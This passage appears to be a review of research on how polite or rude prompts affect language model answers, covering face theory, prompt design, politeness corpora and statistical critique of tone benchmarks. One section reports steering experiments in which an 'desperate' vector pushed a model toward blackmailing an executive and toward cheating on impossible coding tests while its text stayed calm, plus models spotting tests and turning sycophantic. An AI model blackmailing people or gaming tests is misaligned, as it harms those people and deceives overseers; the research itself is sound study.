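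### Can a model have face?

Whether a language model has face depends partly on whose definition we use. Brown and Levinson define face in terms of wants, so a hearer that wants nothing has no face. Goffman's definition is easier to meet, because face comes from the line that a participant keeps up. A chatbot keeps up a line as a patient and knowledgeable helper, which users can accept or mock.

Those who reject the idea can point to how people use chatbots. *How To Do Things With Prompts* interprets its falling counts as a sign that users treat the system as a tool rather than a partner whose face needs care. People are sometimes polite to machines, but *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) notes that face-saving is so ingrained that people do it even with robots that have no self-image to protect. On this view, politeness towards a machine reflects the user's habits.

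The case for applying face to machines is stronger when the machine behaves like a participant in the interaction. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) discusses an earlier objection that face is too strong a concept for interactions between people and computers. It accepts that the objection may hold for websites and ordinary applications, but argues that face suits social robots better. Chatbots fall somewhere in between because they hold conversations but have no body.

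Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* offers a reason that doesn't depend on users. The company, which develops the Claude models, argues that modern training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like characteristics. A character can have face in a useful sense even if nobody feels anything. Readers who know that a character in a novel is proud can predict how he will take an insult, although he doesn't exist. If a model writes the part of an assistant as a novelist writes a character, an insult could change what it writes next.

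Intent also complicates any test of this. According to *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (2024), a face threat lies in what the speaker means to do, not in the wording. A researcher who pastes "Are you completely stupid?" in front of 570 questions doesn't mean it, but the model has only the words to go on.

Goffman's looser sense of face seems enough for predicting a model's answers. The prediction depends on whether something in the model affects its output the way concern for face would affect what a person says. This is an empirical question, but finding that tone changes the output wouldn't settle it, because several other processes could produce the same effect.

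### Rival explanations of a tone effect

If a rude opening lowers a model's score by three points, at least five explanations could account for the drop, and each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | How tone would change the answer | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human reactions | The model continues the text as an insulted person would | The effect vanishes if the prompt first establishes that the speakers are old friends who always talk like this |
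| Match with training text | Good answers followed some styles of question more often than others | An odd compliment hurts as much as an equally odd insult |
| Post-training towards helpfulness | Feedback taught the model particular ways to handle upset or flattering users | The effect is absent from the base model and differs between assistants built on the same base |
| Change of effort | Tone affects how much reasoning the model does before it answers | The effect vanishes when every answer uses the same amount of reasoning |
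| General sensitivity to wording | Any change to the prompt can move the score | Two equally polite versions differ as much as a polite and a rude one |

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) briefly argues that emotion in a prompt may affect models in much the same way it affects people, because models learn by imitating human text that is full of emotion. This is plausible, but a model can only imitate what the text records. Forum threads show plenty of people who answer an insult curtly or stop answering, but they hardly ever show that an insult made someone solve fewer anagrams. Imitation is therefore a stronger reason to expect a change in the manner of an answer than a change in its accuracy.

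Even the manner of a model's answer doesn't always change as an offended person's would. An offended person would more likely say less, but *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that non-polite prompts led GPT-4 to produce over 14 more tokens per answer, at an extra cost of about $0.00017.

Matching with training text would explain the earlier suggestion about perplexity. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarizes work by Zarra and Chiheb that might fit this explanation. They proposed that polite words act as a bias in a model's attention, the calculation of how much each earlier word influences the next one. In 150 pairs of prompts, the polite versions led to text that scored 14.1% higher on linguistic sophistication. Their model was DistilGPT2, a small text predictor without an assistant's post-training, so helpfulness training can't explain the difference. But elaborate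 questions may simply lead to elaborate prose, and sophisticated wording doesn't show that an answer is right.

There is some evidence that post-training also shapes how models respond to tone. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that GPT-4 often met negative prompts with softened or optimistic replies, a pattern it calls "emotional rebound". Positive and neutral prompts almost never drew negative replies. People often answer hostility in kind, so this pattern looks more like a result of assistant training than an imitation of ordinary human behaviour. The effects disappeared on sensitive topics, presumably because of safety training. A comparison with the base model would make the case much stronger. Yin and colleagues have compared base and post-trained models in their work on several languages.

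The idea about effort comes from the 2026 version of *Mind Your Tone*. Dobariya and Kumar describe tones as "soft triggers" for different amounts of reasoning. They suggest that a plain prompt may leave a model in a fast mode that skips intermediate steps, while threats may divert some of its reasoning into policy checks. In their first tests, response times from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite varied by up to 40% across tones. This is weak evidence because response time also depends on answer length and server load. Counting reasoning tokens would be more informative, and fixing their number would be better still.

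The first explanation to rule out is general sensitivity to wording. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, finds no stable relation between tone and performance and warns that models react to small changes in a prompt. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* found that the effects of tone shrank considerably when it pooled results from different subjects. Scattered reactions to wording would produce that result, but so would small effects of tone specific to certain subjects, so pooling doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

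These explanations can also be true at the same time. A model might learn to react to insults from reading forum posts, lose most of that reaction in post-training, and still score differently on two prompts because one of them contains an extra comma.

### Looking inside models

Researchers can also look for the steps between a rude prompt and a worse answer. Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations on other passages from the average on angry passages gives a vector that stands for anger. Researchers can then steer the model by adding this vector to its activations as it writes. If the output changes systematically, the vector has some influence on behaviour.

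In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". They extracted a vector for each emotion and used the vectors to steer the model in several tests.

| Test | What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between activities | Added "blissful" or "hostile" while the model read about an activity | The activity's rating rose by 212 points or fell by 303 |
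| A staged chance to blackmail an executive | Added "desperate" or "calm" | Blackmail went from 22% of trials to 72% or 0% |
| Coding tasks with impossible tests | Moved "desperate" from strongly suppressed to strongly added | Cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% |
| Users with implausible beliefs | Added or suppressed "loving", "happy" or "calm" | Adding them made the model more sycophantic, and suppressing them made it harsher |

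The blackmail test used an early version of the model because the final one recognized the scenario as a test too often. The effects are still large, and some don't show in the wording. In one coding task, the desperate model cheated while its text remained composed. A tester who judges a model's reaction to abuse by whether the reply sounds upset could miss such a change.

A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot reduced it, because the model exposed the executive's affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. This is at least reminiscent of the rudeness experiments, in which people's thinking suffered.

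The preference test bears on whether a model has anything like positive face. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, while formatting data into tables scored 1374. Being trusted is close to what Brown and Levinson meant by having others value what one values. But the model had to pick one option each time, and its developers had trained it to be helpful, so the ratings don't show that it minds when people withhold their trust.

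Steering bypasses the prompt, though. The researchers added desperation directly instead of inducing it with insults. For tone to have a similar effect, the user's words alone would have to produce a similar change, and the evidence on that point gives less support to the idea that a model takes offence.

In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages whose emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. In one, the user complained that the last response was "completely unhelpful" and a waste of time. Across eight such messages, the emotions active at the end of the user's turn barely correlated with those active just before the reply (r = 0.11), which suggests that the model represented the user's emotion separately from the emotion of its own reply. The "loving" vector rose just before the reply in all eight cases, and the model began its answer to the complaint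 by thanking the user for being direct. This result fits imitation of a patient professional, but not simple contagion, in which an angry prompt makes the model angry.

The same study compared the model before and after post-training. The patterns of emotion just before a reply were similar in both versions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones, so the first stage of training seems to supply much of the pattern. Post-training moved the model towards "brooding" and "reflective" and away from "spiteful" and "enthusiastic". When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version said it was flattered, while the post-trained version said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Under Brown and Levinson's theory, lavish approval should please a hearer with positive face, so the base model's reply fits the theory better.

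*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured correct answers to ordinary questions, which none of those tests did. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, along three scales: valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). On logic, coding and mathematics, moderate settings generally worked best. Mild excitement improved the success rate by 4.7% over the neutral setting, and positive valence by 3.4% on average.

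Pleasant emotions weren't always better. When the model worked as an agent on multi-step tasks, it succeeded most often with mildly negative valence, 16% more often than in the neutral state. Mildly negative valence also cut the rate of unsafe outputs by about half. Anyone who thinks kind prompts help by putting a model in a good mood would have to explain these results.

Sun and colleagues checked their method by steering random features of the model instead of those they had linked to emotion. On a logic test, the variation across valence settings fell from 34.1% to 3.4%, so the features they chose mattered. The gains are less certain, because comparing the best of several settings with neutral tends to exaggerate the improvement. Some of the losses may come from answers the model didn't finish. It produced a readable answer within the length limit 33.1% more often with positive than with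 negative valence, and a question without a readable answer counts as a failure however good the reasoning was.

Several other experiments deal with how a model sounds. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered several models towards being happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive, and had another model judge pairs of answers. The judge picked the intended answer in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the trait, where guessing would give 50%. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced emotional expression to particular circuits (groups of connected parts inside a model) and controlled the emotion in the output by adjusting them. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that the emotion in a user's message remained detectable in the model's activations for hundreds of tokens of the reply. Traces of an insult could therefore still be present while the model works out an answer, although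 this doesn't show that they disturb anything.

Critics have questioned what the vectors represent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model may represent fear because it attributes fear to the user or to a fictional character. Steering might then work only because the model uses such concepts to predict text. Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept that their vectors come from the machinery for modelling characters, but reply that the vectors still matter because a model does its work by playing the character of an assistant. Their reply is enough for predicting tone effects, since the prediction depends on whether representing an insult changes the answer and not on whether the model feels insulted.

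The more important objection here comes from *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), which points out that human emotions reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's emotion vectors influence its output without doing so. Porath and Erez proposed that rudeness harms people's work by disrupting their attention. If models lack that mechanism, the experiments on students give little reason to expect rudeness to make a model less accurate, even one that represents the insult very well.

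Researchers could test this directly by combining the two approaches. They would give a model a rude prompt, measure how far its activations move along the vectors for anger or desperation, and then steer them back while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the score recovered, that would show that rudeness affects it through those representations. The steering would need care. *VSPO* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers construct the vector, where they apply it and how strongly, and that one vector can alter several traits at once. The test would also need a vector for politeness, because the experiments above changed emotions and so are more relevant to insults and threats than to the difference between "Explain this" and "Could you explain this?"

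Research across languages gives a separate reason to doubt predictions based on local norms. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) analysed emotion inside models across layers, datasets and languages, and found that a few dimensions capture much of its structure. *SEDATE* (2026), a method for curbing aggressive output, finds the neurons linked to aggression in each language and keeps those the languages share. If a model processes hostility in Hebrew and English largely through the same parts, its reactions might differ less between the two languages than their speakers' reactions do. But each language also has aggression neurons that the others don't share, and these could produce some of the local differences.

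## Writing prompts that differ only in tone

To show that politeness improved an answer, a tester has to rule out clearer wording and chance reactions to particular words. The tester has to do this while writing the prompts, because the tester can't use statistics to separate these causes afterwards.

### The procedure

1. List the task content before writing any prompt: what the model should do, to what, within what limits and how strictly. Anything else, such as a reason for asking, should appear in every version or in none.
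2. Choose categories that the theory recognizes, and keep bluntness apart from insult. A rewriting prompt in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) defines impolite as "direct, curt, or somewhat rude", which puts "Explain this" in the same group as "Explain this, stupid". Even categories taken from the theory can go wrong. *No Universal Courtesy* gives "Could you please help me understand" as an example of positive politeness, although "could you" is a standard form of negative politeness.
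3. Write several wordings for each category. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) used five prompts for each kind of rewriting so as not to depend on a single formulation. If five polite versions differ by four points among themselves, a gap of three points between one polite and one rude version means little.
4. Match the length. Softening takes words, so polite prompts tend to be longer. Writing a short and a long version in every category helps to separate length from tone, as long as the extra words add nothing to the task.
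5. Check that every version still asks for the same thing.
6. Have native speakers rate the versions without seeing the labels, and drop any version that they put in the wrong category. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, had native speakers rank eight versions from most to least polite. A ranking forces an order on versions that sound equally polite, so a scale that allows ties is safer.

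Raters also need to know the setting. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, told their raters to imagine an email from a co-worker. Someone who imagines one from a stranger may well score the same words differently.

### One request, four strategies

The example request has four pieces of content: what to do (explain), what to explain (the paragraph below), how long the answer should be (two sentences), and that this is a requirement. The table gives a first draft in English and Japanese, which native speakers would still have to rate.

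| Strategy | English | Japanese | Roughly what the Japanese means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | "Explain the paragraph below in two sentences." | *Tsugi no danraku o nibun de setsumei seyo.* | The same, in the style of an exam paper |
| Positive politeness | "Let's work this out together. Explain the paragraph below in two sentences, okay?" | *Issho ni kangaeyō. Tsugi no danraku o nibun de setsumei shite ne.* | "Let's think together", then the request in a casual form with a friendly ending |
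| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could you explain the paragraph below in two sentences?" | *Osoreirimasu ga, tsugi no danraku o nibun de setsumei shite itadakemasen ka.* | "I'm sorry, but could I not receive the favour of your explaining it?" |
| Off record | "I keep rereading the paragraph below and getting nowhere." | *Tsugi no danraku wa, nando yonde mo wakaranai n desu ga...* | "However often I read it, I don't understand it, but..." |

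The first three versions keep all four pieces of content. The hint keeps only the paragraph and mentions neither an explanation nor two sentences. Adding "Two sentences would be plenty" would restore the limit, but the request would then be so obvious that the speaker could hardly deny making it.

Japanese has no single equivalent of the bald English version. *Setsumei seyo* suits an exam paper, *setsumei shite* suits a friend, and *setsumei shiro* is a rough order. All three are direct, but Yin and colleagues' Japanese raters ranked *shite* as the most polite and *shiro* as the least. A tester who picks *shiro* because it is the plain imperative makes the Japanese prompt harsher than the English one.

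### When tone changes the task

Hedges are the easiest way to change a task by accident. "Perhaps you could keep it to about two sentences" is gentler than "in two sentences", but it also allows three. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* includes a "cautious tone" rewriting category, which makes claims more measured. Changing "the bridge is unsafe" to "the bridge may be unsafe" changes the claim as well as the tone.

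Instructions about length and reasoning cause a similar problem. Yin and colleagues' most polite English prompts tell the model that it doesn't need to give reasons. Their plain prompt forbids reasons, and the rudest adds a threat. A model that takes the polite version literally is free to work through the question in writing, which may help it get the answer right. Rude wording such as "Don't waste my time" can also sound like a request for a short answer, so a model that gives a shorter one may just be following instructions. The remedy is to put the same instruction about length and reasoning in every version and confine the rudeness to words that carry no instruction, such as "you useless thing".

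Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, measured how often rewriting changes the meaning. They took 13 remarks language models had made while playing the party game Werewolf and had a model rewrite each one once in each of the four strategies. Two of the researchers judged the rewrites without knowing which strategy the model was aiming for. They left out three bald rewrites that had failed the automatic checks.

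| Strategy requested | Rewrites | Both researchers recognized it | Both thought the meaning survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Positive politeness | 13 | 92% | 85% |
| Negative politeness | 13 | 77% | 92% |
| Off record | 13 | 69% | 8% |

Only one hint in 13 kept its meaning. In one case, an accusation that a player "looks like a wolf protecting the partner who vouched for him" became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." A more skilled rewriter might do somewhat better, but a hint must be deniable, so it can't state the request as firmly as an open version. A tester who wants to include hints could ask raters to write down what the speaker wants, then keep only the hints that most raters interpret the same way.

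Bald rewrites, by contrast, tended to cut the speaker's reasons. "Vote against player 2" is blunter than "Vote against player 2, because nobody ever attacks him at night", but it is also a weaker argument.

People don't agree very well about whether meaning has stayed the same. The two researchers agreed on this for 37 of 52 items, but both said "yes" so often that they would have agreed on about 34 by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed more about strategy, choosing the same one for 43 items, which gives a kappa of 0.77. The annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* similarly agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but not on which claims had changed. Asking about each item on the content list separately ("Does this still require two sentences?") should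 work better than asking whether the meaning is the same.

Automatic checks can also disagree. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) tested two methods of toning down emotional text. Their rewrites scored almost the same, 0.846 and 0.827, on a common measure of similarity in meaning. A second program checked whether each rewrite followed logically from the original. With one method, 95.1% of the rewrites passed this check. With the other, only 27.8% did, mainly because that method added information. A rewrite can therefore score high on similarity even when it adds information.

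Another risk is that a model used to write the variants may even out their tone. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) compares this to the audio process that narrows the gap between loud and quiet sounds. One of its rewriting prompts has an instruction to preserve the writer's tone, "including how angry, polite, sarcastic or distressed it sounds". Such an instruction is worth adding, but people still need to check the result.

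### Why a translated formula can lose its politeness

A literal Japanese version of "Can you explain?" is *setsumei dekimasu ka*, which sounds more like a question about the hearer's ability than a request. The polite version in the table uses a verb for receiving a favour that has no equivalent in "could you", so a translator has to change the words to keep the politeness.

The same kind of expression can be polite in one language and rude in another. Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Styles across Languages*, had native speakers rate the politeness of comments by Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They trained a model to predict the ratings and measured how much each kind of expression raised or lowered the prediction. Thanks and apologies counted as polite in all four languages. Yes/no questions counted as polite in English but mildly rude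 in the other three, especially Chinese. Words like "mate" counted as rude in English and Chinese but polite in Japanese.

Havaldar and her colleagues found that "please" was a sign of politeness only in Japanese. Srinivasan and Choi's results in *TyDiP* (2022), which covers Wikipedia discussions in nine languages, seem to contradict this, since "please" went with higher politeness scores in every language except Spanish. But their texts were all requests phrased as questions, where "please" often follows something like "could you". Havaldar's team included every type of sentence, and in one of their rude examples an editor tells another to "please read the archives".

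Usage can also differ within one language. According to *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), "please" is routine in British English, but Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. Raters for an English prompt should therefore come from the country whose norms the tester has in mind.

Machine translation tends to lose differences in politeness. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, trained a separate model to score politeness in each language, then compared the scores of original texts with those of their translations. Perfectly preserved politeness would give a correlation of 1, but the correlation was 0.61 for plain translation into English and only 0.39 for translation into Japanese. Translations also became more neutral. The standard deviation of politeness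 scores, a measure of their spread, was 0.20 for text by Japanese speakers but 0.09 for English text translated into Japanese. A tester who translates English prompts at eight levels of politeness into Japanese may therefore get eight prompts that all sound fairly neutral.

Ordinary measures of translation quality didn't detect the problem, so a high score doesn't rule it out. Telling the model to preserve the style raised the Japanese correlation to 0.55, and showing it suitable examples by native speakers raised the correlation to 0.70. It is simpler to give native speakers the content list and ask them to write the prompts from scratch.

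### Tools for rating politeness

Software can rate the tone of prompts when there are too many for people to read, but it learns from people's ratings of particular kinds of text. The main public collections of rated text come from Wikipedia discussions. *ADAB* (2026) is a collection for Arabic, which the earlier ones below don't cover.

| Collection | Languages | Texts | What raters could choose |
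|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Politeness Corpus, by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues | English | About 11,000 | A point on a slider |
| TyDiP, by Srinivasan and Choi | Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans, Hungarian | 500 in each | A score from -3 to 3 |
| Holistic Politeness Dataset, by Havaldar and colleagues | English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese | 5,700 in each | Five levels from rude to polite |
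| *ADAB* | Arabic | 10,000 | Polite, neutral or impolite |

The Stanford corpus also includes requests from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Its politeness scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Wikipedia requests with "could you" or "would you" averaged 0.47, compared with 0.09 for "can you" or "will you". "Please" averaged 0.49 in the middle of a sentence but -0.30 at the start, so putting "please" in front of an imperative may not make a prompt sound polite to American raters.

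A classifier trained on the corpus judged 84% of Wikipedia requests correctly, close to the 87% scored by a new set of human raters. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, it scored 68%, while people scored 81%. Both tests used only the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests. In the middle half, all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite only 3% to 8% of the time. A score from such a classifier can help separate courtesy from hostility, but it is weak evidence that one courteous prompt is slightly more polite than another.

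The Stanford and TyDiP texts all end with a question, so neither collection contains a bare request like "Explain this." The Holistic Politeness Dataset includes all types of sentence, so it is a better starting point for prompts. But its raters agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.186, and the researchers got a similar 0.153 when they converted the Stanford ratings to the same five levels. The scoring models that Havaldar and Stein later trained on this dataset had a typical error of 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is large when the standard deviation of native speakers' own texts was only 0.20 to 0.23, so a single score is a poor measure of one prompt, and averages over many prompts are more useful.

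TyDiP also supports the use of native raters. Its raters scored requests in their own language and in English, their second language. The average correlation between raters was 0.46 in their own language and 0.36 in English, and every group except the Tamil speakers agreed more in their own language. The best classifier's accuracy averaged 81% across the nine languages but was only 67% in Russian. In six of the languages, it was at least ten points below estimated human accuracy.

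Testers can also ask a large language model to judge politeness. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts found a model reliable on obvious cues such as "thank you" but thought it gave too much credit to hedges and to phrases like "could you". Li and colleagues' judge, GPT Luna 5.6, matched the researchers on 91% of the rewrites whose strategy they had agreed on. On an outside set of feedback about people's performances, it matched 70% of the labels but found only one of 14 hints. Recognizing those hints depended on knowing the speaker's real opinion, which the judge didn't know, so the failure was due as much to the nature of hints as to the model.

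### Replaying a game with the tone changed

Li and colleagues then ran the most carefully controlled test so far of politeness strategies among models. In their version of Werewolf, seven copies of a DeepSeek model play each other. Two are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. The werewolves choose a victim every night, and two other players have powers to investigate or protect someone. After each day, every player rates the others' reliability from 1 to 10.

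Each player first chose a move in a fixed format, such as recommending that player 1 vote against player 2, and then put it into words. The other players saw only the words. This let the researchers rewrite a remark while keeping a record of what it had to convey. For example, "you should vote to execute P2 today" became "let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2 today", followed by the same reason. A program checked each rewrite for missing players or roles and for new hedges, and a second model checked that the reasons were still there. If two attempts failed, the other players saw the original wording.

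The researchers played 30 games and saved each one at the start of every day. They then replayed each day for every living player, with that player's remarks rewritten, which made 289 combinations of player and day. The four settings were bald to everyone, friendly to everyone, and two mixtures that depended on whether the speaker trusted the listener. They left out hints because so few had kept their meaning, and negative politeness because hedging would have made the speaker sound less committed to a claim.

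They also replayed every day twice without rewriting anything, because the model doesn't always give the same response to the same prompt, even on the setting that should make it most consistent. In these control replays, 16.0% of the other players' votes and 9.9% of night-time choices differed from the original game, and reliability ratings changed by 0.62 points on average. Without this control, a researcher could easily have attributed all of these differences to the politeness of the rewritten remarks.

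The next table shows how much more the decisions changed when the researchers rewrote the remarks. The figures are percentage points above the control, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Setting | Votes | Night-time choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bald to everyone | +1.0 (-0.9 to +2.8) | +2.3 (+0.4 to +4.0) |
| Friendly to everyone | -1.4 (-3.2 to +0.4) | +1.5 (-1.3 to +4.5) |
| Bald to trusted listeners, friendly to others | -0.7 (-3.2 to +1.8) | +1.7 (-0.6 to +4.3) |
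| Friendly to trusted listeners, bald to others | -1.0 (-2.6 to +0.5) | +1.4 (-0.7 to +3.6) |

None of these effects remained significant once the researchers corrected for running 12 tests. Reliability ratings changed almost exactly as much as in the control, with every interval for the difference within 0.01 points of zero. In a separate exploratory analysis, villagers and their allies rated speakers who were friendly to everyone 0.08 points lower, the opposite of what friendliness is supposed to achieve. This effect is tiny and could be due to chance.

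The result for trust is fairly convincing for this model in this game. The result for votes is less precise, because the intervals still include changes of two or three points. The bald setting was also a weak treatment, because most remarks were bald already. In another 30 games without rewriting, the judge classed 88% of 1,429 remarks as bald, 8% as positive politeness, 3% as hints and 2% as negative politeness. In addition, 11% of the remarks in the bald setting kept their original wording because the rewrites failed. The friendly settings gave a much stronger contrast.

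Bald remarks made up 86% to 89% of the total in every role, even for werewolves, who need the others to trust them. Politeness varied more with the type of remark, as players softened 18% of their recommendations but only 1% of their challenging questions.

A companion experiment on vocabulary and sentence structure used a same-style paraphrase as a control, which the politeness experiment lacked. Simpler and richer language each changed votes about four percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, though these effects weren't statistically significant after correction either. If the effects are real, the players may have been reacting to any change of style. A same-tone paraphrase is easy to add and would show whether a polite version has more effect than rewording alone.

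All the players were instances of one model in one seven-player game, and each replay lasted a single day. Nobody read the rewrites used in the replays. Two of the study's authors judged the earlier sample, and their agreement about meaning rarely exceeded chance. The experiment measured whether players believed and followed one another, so it can't show whether a user's tone makes a model answer questions less accurately. It left out negative politeness and insults, so it didn't test "Could you explain this?" or "Explain this, you idiot."

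## Testing the effect of tone in one language

Most experiments on tone put polite or rude openings before multiple-choice questions in English. Scores usually differ by only a few percentage points, so the conclusion depends on how many questions the researchers used and how they ruled out chance.

### Fifty questions

In October 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported that rude prompts worked better than polite ones. They had ChatGPT write 50 questions on mathematics, science and history, and worded each one in five tones. The very polite openings included "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Neutral questions had no opening. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered every version ten times, giving only the letter of its choice. The fixed instruction before each question included "Please answer", so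 even the rudest prompts were partly polite.

In May 2026, Dobariya and Kumar published a repeat with the same questions and the same model.

| Tone | Average score, 2025 | Average score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

Scores no longer rose steadily from very polite to very rude prompts. The gap between those two tones shrank from 4 points to 0.4, and neutral prompts fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom.

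On a 50-question test, each question is worth two points, so the original 4-point gap amounts to two questions. If tone made no difference, any question that the model got right in only one of the two tones would be equally likely to be right in either tone. Two such questions would both be right in the same tone half the time, so even if rudeness had fixed two answers and spoiled none, this would be very weak evidence that it helps. At least six answers would have to change, all in the same direction, to pass the usual 5% threshold for significance, which would be a gap of 12 points.

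### What ten reruns can show

Dobariya and Kumar's own statistics looked much stronger. They used paired t-tests on the scores from the ten runs and found significant differences between eight of the ten pairs of tones.

This test measures whether the gap between two tones is large compared with the variation from run to run. GPT-4o got 40 or 41 questions right in every very polite run and between 41 and 43 in every very rude run. With so little variation, a gap of two questions looks very large.

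If a model always gave the same answers and missed one extra question after "Would you be so kind", every rerun would show the same gap. The evidence would look overwhelming after a thousand reruns, but it would still come from only one question.

The repeat shows how misleading this can be. In the first study, the test found very polite prompts significantly worse than neutral ones (p = 0.002), but in the second it found them significantly better (p = 0.02). Both results can't be true of GPT-4o in general, unless OpenAI changed the model between the studies.

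Reruns are still useful for measuring a model's randomness, as the unaltered replays of the Werewolf games did. But a study needs many questions to support a claim about questions in general, and several polite phrases to support one about politeness. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, asked models to judge search results using three very deferential wordings. With one model, one wording cut agreement with human judges from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.27, while the other two did no such harm. A politeness classifier had given all three wordings the same score. Someone who tested only the harmful wording, even a hundred times, would have wrongly concluded that deference in general harms the model's judgement.

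A suitable test compares the tones question by question. If the model answers each question once, or gives the same answer every time, the tester can use McNemar's test. This test excludes the questions that the model got right in both tones or wrong in both, and checks whether the rest favour one tone more than chance would explain. Cochran's Q extends the test to three or more tones. If the model answers each question ten times, the tester can average the ten scores and run a t-test across the questions. Fifty questions then count as 50 observations, however many times the model answered them.

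The number of questions needed depends on how often the answers change with tone. In one comparison discussed below, about 6% of questions got a right answer in one tone and a wrong answer in the other. At that rate, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy gap between two tones would be roughly as follows.

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7 points either way |
| 570 | 2 points either way |
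| 2,200 | 1 point either way |

### Seven tones on 570 questions

In their May study, Dobariya and Kumar also used 570 MMLU questions, added flattery and threats, and tested GPT-4o and three other inexpensive models. In July 2026, Kumar and Dobariya tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions again, this time with openings of similar length and an instruction to reason step by step. Those openings, quoted at the start, range from "Oh flawless, brilliant system" to "You must answer this instantly".

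| Model | Best in May | Worst in May | Spread | Best in July | Worst in July | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 81.3% | Threatening, 79.3% | 2.1 | Rude, 89.0% | Neutral, 87.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | Neutral, 82.4% | Threatening, 71.2% | 11.1 | Very rude, 87.0% | Polite, 86.2% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.7% | Neutral, 89.4% | 1.3 | Neutral, 90.1% | Rude, 87.7% | 2.5 |
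| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 73.0% | Sycophantic, 60.5% | 12.5 | Neutral, 88.3% | Rude, 85.3% | 3.0 |

No tone was consistently best. Neutral prompts went from best to worst on GPT-4o and from worst to best on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Threats produced Gemini 2.5 Flash's highest score in May but the lowest scores on both OpenAI models.

In May, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 59 fewer questions correctly with flattery than with neutral prompts, 38 fewer with threats and 22 fewer with very rude openings. The model gave effectively the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar couldn't use a test based on variation between runs and used McNemar's test instead. All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

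It is less clear that tone caused these drops. The neutral questions had no opening, while one of the flattering openings was two sentences long, calling the model "the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed" and praising its wisdom. Any long, irrelevant passage might have had a similar effect, and the study didn't test one in a neutral tone. When Kumar and Dobariya used a shorter flattering opening and asked for reasoning, the same model scored only 1.4 points lower with flattery than with the neutral prompt.

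GPT-5-nano's response to threats changed even more. In May, openings such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" lowered its score by 11 points. In July, after a threat to wipe its "environment", it scored half a point higher than after the neutral opening. The policy checks that Dobariya and Kumar suspect might explain the drop in May, but the model might also simply have refused to answer some questions after a violent threat. This kind of test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the score could fall even if the model reasoned no worse.

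The May study also reports that tone significantly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash in 39 of the 57 subjects. In the most sensitive subjects, such as professional law and formal logic, accuracy differed by 18 to 23 percentage points between the best and worst tones. With ten questions per subject, this difference is again about two questions, and Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge that ten are too few.

### Working through the largest gap in July

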